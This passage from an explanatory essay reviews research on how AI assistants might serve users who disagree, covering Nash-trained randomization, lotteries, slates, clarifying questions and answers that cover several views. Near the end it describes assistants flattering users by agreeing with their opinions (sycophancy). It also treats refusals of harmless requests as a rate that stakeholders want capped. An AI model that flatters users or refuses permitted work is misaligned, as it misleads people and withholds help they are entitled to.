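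The second run lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 2.1 points, while the first left it almost unchanged. Ordinary supervised training on the same mathematical distributions made the model match them more closely, but lowered its score by 10 points on MMLU and 23 on a test of following instructions. All the tasks had a limited set of possible answers, and Arabi and colleagues leave free-form text for future work.

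Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 open models only to produce random numbers from named mathematical distributions. This typically cut the error on families of distributions not seen in training to between a half and a quarter of its earlier level. The training also changed answers to more ordinary requests, such as naming a random city or animal. When the researchers made each request 100 times, the share of distinct answers from Gemma 3 27B rose from 6 to as much as 40 percent. The training helped only partly with placing the correct answer evenly among the options of multiple-choice questions, and arithmetic reasoning got substantially worse. The researchers suspect the cause is training on short answers without reasoning. They recommend an ordinary random number generator whenever someone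 can write the distribution down.

### How to test a Nash policy

These experiments show that current models are poor at carrying out stated probabilities without a tool, but they don't show that NLHF fails to produce a lasting mixture. Nash training changes how often the model gives each answer, and neither the training nor the user's question includes an instruction to randomize. A model could use a random number tool perfectly and still give every user the same favourite colour. The small model that Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained gave each colour a third of the time without any instruction to mix, though only on one prompt with one-word answers.

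A direct test would need ordinary prompts on which people's preferences form a cycle. Researchers would collect full sets of comparisons for many prompts and keep those where the cycle is clear and no answer outside the cycle beats those in it. They would then train some copies of a model with NLHF and others with RLHF, and calculate the mixture that NLHF should produce with the KL penalty used. They should keep some prompts out of training to test whether the model mixes on new questions or has only memorized proportions for old ones.

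The researchers would ask each question several hundred times in new conversations, without mentioning probabilities, and group the responses by the answer they give. With 400 responses, the measured share of an answer that should appear half the time has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish the Nash proportions of 50, 33 and 17 percent from equal thirds. The researchers should include prompts with a Condorcet winner, because a model that varied its answers to those too would be more varied in general rather than following the Nash policy.

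Finally, they would repeat the test with reasoning turned on. If the mixture appeared only without reasoning, they could keep each piece of reasoning fixed and sample the final answer again. A given piece of reasoning could produce the same answer every time, as long as different pieces led to different answers in the right proportions. If nearly all the reasoning led to the same answer, the model would be breaking the tie before drawing an answer.

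## What could serve disagreeing users without a draw for every prompt?

A developer can avoid a separate draw for every prompt by making each draw cover more answers. The developer can also drop the lottery and handle disagreement another way, such as by describing both sides or asking users what they want.

### One draw per conversation or per user

Software can pick a random number when a conversation starts and use it for every answer in that conversation, or it can store one number with each user's account. The table compares these arrangements, assuming that nothing else makes the answers vary.

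| What shares a draw | Same answer later in the conversation | Same answer next week | Same answer for another user | How long an unlucky draw lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response | usually | no | no | one response |
| One conversation | yes | no | no | one conversation |
| One user | yes | yes | no | as long as the account |
| All users | yes | yes | yes | as long as the policy |

Every arrangement gives users the same chances before the draw, but the results can differ greatly. Suppose the public is split evenly between two moral outlooks that give opposite answers to 100 questions, and the assistant is equally likely to follow either one. If it draws separately for each question, each user can expect about 50 answers that fit their outlook, give or take 5. If it draws one outlook per user, about half of the users get 100 answers that fit and the rest get none.

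The single draw at least gives each user coherent advice. A developer could spread the luck more evenly by combining the stored number with the question. Ana would then always get the same answer to the same question but a new draw for each new question, so her answers would again mix the two outlooks. With one draw per conversation, a user who dislikes the outlook can start another conversation.

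A permanent draw for each user is hard to justify, because an assistant that can store a random number for Carla can just as easily store her preference for blue.

### Splitting conversations between two versions

Companies already send some conversations to one version of a model and the rest to another, usually to compare the two versions. In *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries*, Teh and Goldberg (2026) treat such a split as a lottery that could satisfy people with conflicting requirements. In their example, a safety team limits harmful replies and a hospital limits refusals.

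| | Harmful replies to risky prompts | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Strict version | 0.2% | 12% |
| Lenient version | 1% | 2% |
| Two thirds strict, one third lenient | 0.47% | 8.7% |
| Limit | 0.5% (safety team) | 9% (hospital) |

The mixture meets both limits, as would any mixture that sends between 62.5 and 70 percent of conversations to the strict version. Neither version meets both alone. If a regulator also capped harmful replies at 0.3 percent, at least 87.5 percent of conversations would have to go to the strict version. The hospital accepts at most 70 percent, so no mixture would satisfy everyone.

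These probabilities have a clearer basis than the margins behind a Nash policy, because they come from limits people set on rates a developer can measure. However, the limits apply only to averages. If the developer gave the whole hospital the strict version, the assistant would refuse 12 percent of the hospital's harmless requests. If the developer instead assigned each doctor a version, some doctors would permanently face six times as many refusals as their colleagues. A new draw for each conversation avoids this, but the assistant may then give one doctor an answer that it refuses to give another. A single version of intermediate caution might meet both limits without a draw.

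The people with requirements, whom Teh and Goldberg call stakeholders, may be unwilling or unable to state their limits. The developer can still ask them whether they would accept a proposed mixture, and look for the one that the fewest would reject. Teh and Goldberg prove that with three or more versions, a developer who uses a fixed method to choose whom to ask cannot guarantee anything to anyone else.

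To see why, suppose everyone the developer asks accepts any mixture of versions 1 and 2. If the developer chooses version 1, the people it didn't ask might all accept only version 2. If it chooses anything else, they might all accept only version 1. Either way, a single version would have satisfied everybody.

Asking a random sample of stakeholders solves this problem, and the sample doesn't have to grow with the number of stakeholders to keep the same accuracy. In simulations with 500 stakeholders and three versions, the mixture chosen from a random sample of 120 stakeholders had, on average, fewer than 10 more rejections than the best possible mixture.

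### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe three ways a model can reflect people's different values:

- *Overton pluralism* means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree with it.
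- *Steerable pluralism* means that the model can adopt a perspective someone specifies and answer faithfully from it.
- *Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as the people in a chosen population would.

Distributional pluralism amounts to a proportional lottery. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it mainly for simulating populations, for example to test a survey before giving it to real people. They discuss advice under Overton pluralism instead, and say randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control. They also ask which population a general assistant such as ChatGPT should match.

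Researchers have nevertheless worked least on Overton pluralism, the form that best suits advice. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviewed 70 works available by mid-October 2026. Only 29 of them specified both a form of pluralism and a group of real people to measure it against. Among these, 18 entries concerned distributional pluralism, 16 steerable and 4 Overton, with some works counted more than once because they tested several combinations.

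A model can also match a population's overall preferences while making large errors about the groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, one group chooses option A 80 percent of the time, and another group of equal size chooses it 20 percent of the time. A model that swaps the two rates still matches the overall figure of 50 percent.

Standard assistant training seems to weaken both steering and matching. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) introduces a training method of the same name that is meant to repair this. Models trained with it usually adapted to examples in a prompt as well as the original pretrained models did, and in 9 of 15 comparisons they had the best-calibrated probabilities.

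### Covering several views in one answer

Some assistants already tend to give answers that cover more than one view. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on 434 contested questions, such as whether the gender pay gap is a myth. Each version answered each question five times. The base model mostly answered either yes or no, while the chat model mostly presented both sides.

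The chat model's responses shared about twice as large a proportion of their words as the base model's did. But they were also about eleven times as long, and a single one could contain useful points that the base model spread over several responses. Lake and colleagues looked for what the chat model left out on 50 other open-ended questions and found mostly unhelpful material.

So even if training narrows a model's answers, users lose little when every response contains both sides. They lose more when a response is one word long or takes a side, as in the survey experiments where GPT-4o kept choosing the same option. Llama 2 is an old model, though, and an answer that presents both sides may still leave out some of the main views.

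*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how many views newer models include. 1,208 Americans each wrote down their views on some of 60 questions, voted on each other's statements and rated how well eight models' answers represented them. The researchers grouped people by their votes and counted a group's viewpoint as covered if the group rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average. The models covered between 35 and 41 percent of viewpoints on average, while covering exactly one viewpoint per question would have scored 17 percent.

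Fuller coverage makes answers longer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that presented only two of them, the case for stricter laws and one mixed position, would cover the views of about two thirds of the people. Adding the other four to cover the remaining third could make the answer much longer.

An answer that covers several views can also create false balance by giving a fringe view as much space as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has. An answer saying that the public is almost evenly divided would inform every user, whereas a 51 to 49 lottery would show the split only to someone who collected many answers. Stating the split may also be easier for a model to get right, since GPT-4o's description of the distribution of survey answers was more accurate than the distribution of its own sampled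 answers.

Including more views doesn't necessarily make an answer seem neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues could compare seven models with an earlier study of political slant. The models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more biased, though seven models are too few to establish a pattern.

### Offering a slate

An assistant can offer a *slate* of separate answers and let the user choose, instead of combining views in one text. Halpern and colleagues list this as one way to use an ensemble of reward functions that represent different preferences. In the colour puzzle, a slate of red, blue and green contains everyone's favourite, so no draw is needed.

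The user has to read more and choose, which is easy with three colours but tedious with three long essays. The developer also has to decide which answer comes first, since users may not read past it. A random order would be a mild use of chance, because every user could still see every answer.

A slate helps only if its answers differ in the viewpoints they cover. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it, coverage rose to 69 percent, so someone who read all eight answers would still have missed almost a third of the viewpoints.

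Asking one model to answer as different kinds of people can help. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) reports that doing this for book reviews covered more of the topics in human reviews than temperature sampling did. With these prompts, Gemini 2.5 covered 98 percent of the topics and GPT-4 at most 63 percent, but all the models covered far fewer of the opinions people expressed about those topics. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* reports that in other open-ended writing, too, models' responses cluster around the most typical human ones and miss many of the unusual ones. A slate of answers written by one model may therefore leave out the people whom a mixture was supposed to include.

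### Asking the user first

A clarifying question can make both the lottery and the slate unnecessary, but it takes the user some effort to answer. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model this trade-off. Each user has $n$ yes-or-no preferences. There are two types of user with opposite tastes, and each preference departs from what is usual for the user's type with probability $p$. The assistant asks about $k$ preferences and guesses the rest. If it makes $B$ wrong guesses, the user's utility is

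$$U = n-k-B$$

A question therefore costs the user as much as a wrong guess. Suppose there are ten preferences, each departs from its type 10 percent of the time, and 90 percent of users belong to one type. The formula gives these expected utilities:

| | Majority user | Minority user | Average user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| One question | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

If the assistant asks no questions, it guesses that everyone has the majority's tastes. This gives the highest average, but the assistant gets almost everything wrong for minority users. If it asks one question, it can guess the user's other tastes from the type that the answer suggests. The two groups then do equally well, though the majority does moderately worse than it would without the question.

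Park and colleagues also used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, and counted each question as 0.3 times as bad as a wrong guess. Asking four questions gave the highest average utility. As they put more weight on users who did badly, the best number rose to nine and then to all ten. Few people would answer ten questions before ordering dinner, so an assistant designed to give equality a lot of weight could become annoying to use.

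They also prove that once the assistant has its answers, a single well-chosen response does at least as well as any lottery. This holds even if we care about inequality, as long as we measure inequality by what users actually receive. Someone who shares Diamond's view that a fair chance has value in itself would reject that measure.

### Tailoring answers to the user

An assistant that already knows a user's preferences can tailor its answers without asking. This has few drawbacks for matters of taste, but for contested opinions it can mean telling people what they already believe. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) point out that if an assistant agrees with every user, its answers as a whole match the distribution of opinion. It would pass a test of distributional pluralism even though no user ever encountered an opposing view.

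Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* that models covered fewer views on subjective questions once the user had revealed a belief. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that an assistant should point out when other reasonable views conflict with the user's, and change its own position only when given a good reason.

Some researchers steer models towards groups rather than individuals. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted four small open models to 13 American groups, defined by characteristics such as party, sex and income. The most effective of their three methods trained a model to prefer its group's most common survey answers. On questions where those answers differed between groups, the models chose their own group's answer 41 percent of the time, up from 29 percent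 before training.

Every group gained, but unequally. The models already matched Democrats better than Republicans, and training roughly doubled the gap. It also changed how readily the models agreed with users on unrelated questions, in ways that differed by group. Because the training used only each group's most common answer, it would still leave out people who disagree with most of their group.

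It is often better to tailor answers to a user's circumstances than to their opinions. If Ana asks whether private school would suit her daughter, it helps to know the family's income and the schools nearby, but Ana's views on education policy matter little.

### One question, four kinds of answer

We can compare the main options on the policy question of whether the government should give parents vouchers for private schools. Suppose Ana supports vouchers, Carla opposes them and Bob is undecided. Supporting vouchers is the more conservative position in the United States.

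In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 7,434 Americans rated AI answers on 20 contested issues, including vouchers. For each issue, GPT-5.4 wrote one-sided answers and balanced answers with a short paragraph for each side. The approval scores below run from 0 to 1 and are averages over all 20 issues. I calculated the lottery's scores from those of the one-sided answers, and the personalized row assumes that each user gets the answer that argues for their side.

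| Answer | Equal chances | Consistency | Does the user learn that people disagree? | Conservative approval | Liberal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, against vouchers | none for Ana's view | same for everyone | no | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Fair coin between the two sides | yes | changes between draws | only by asking again | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Covering both sides | no draw needed | same for everyone | yes | 0.68 | 0.69 |
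| Personalized | no draw needed | varies with the user's opinion | no | 0.74 | 0.75 |

If the two sides are equally large, the coin toss earns the same average approval as the fixed answer. It gives Ana a chance of hearing her side argued but makes Carla less likely to hear hers. The covering answer does better than the coin toss for both of them. Changing the odds would not help, because conservatives and liberals would each approve of the lottery as much as the covering answer only if it argued their own side at least 78 percent of the time.

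Personalization scores highest, partly because people approve of answers that agree with them. It doesn't help Bob, who has no opinion to match. The fixed answer and the lottery each give him one side's case, and he may not realize there is another. Only the covering answer gives him both cases to compare.

A covering answer could also change the result of Nash training. Suppose 51 percent of people oppose vouchers and 49 percent support them. If only one-sided answers are available, the Nash policy always argues against vouchers. Now suppose a balanced answer is also available, and everyone prefers it to the other side's answer. If at least 2 percent of voucher opponents prefer it to their own side's answer too, it becomes the Condorcet winner, and the policy gives it every time.

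The averages hide large differences between issues. On abortion, conservatives rated the balanced answer 26 points out of 100 lower than the answer on their own side. That gap is nearly as large as the average gap, across all issues, between their ratings of answers on their own side and answers on the opposing side. Stray and colleagues attribute the abortion result to people objecting to the other side being included at all. One participant who read a balanced answer on vouchers replied, "There are not two sides of this coin". Such strong disapproval was unusual, occurring in 4 percent of ratings of balanced answers and 14 percent of ratings of one-sided ones.

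### When there is room for only one answer

Answers that cover several views need space, and so do slates. Sorensen and colleagues note that Overton pluralism requires long responses, so it can't help when an assistant has to fill in a single box on a form. Declining to pick a side doesn't always solve the problem either. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that if a user describes a plan that would harm someone, a response that takes no position may seem to approve of it.

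Disagreement over what an assistant should refuse is even harder to accommodate. If people disagree about whether it should explain lock-picking, it can't satisfy both sides by giving the instructions along with the case against giving them. Asking users what they prefer or personalizing the answers doesn't help, because both methods consult the people who want the instructions and leave out the householders who bear the risk. The developer has to choose one rule for everyone, because if it split conversations between a strict and a lenient version, users who were refused could ask again until they got the lenient one.

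Wu and Bodhwani accept that combining preferences into one response can be useful when a system must choose an action. An AI agent that books dinner for a family can describe everyone's tastes, but it can reserve only one table. It can ask the family to vote or look for a restaurant that everyone finds acceptable. If the vote is tied and tables are running out, it has to choose a restaurant by some rule or toss a coin.
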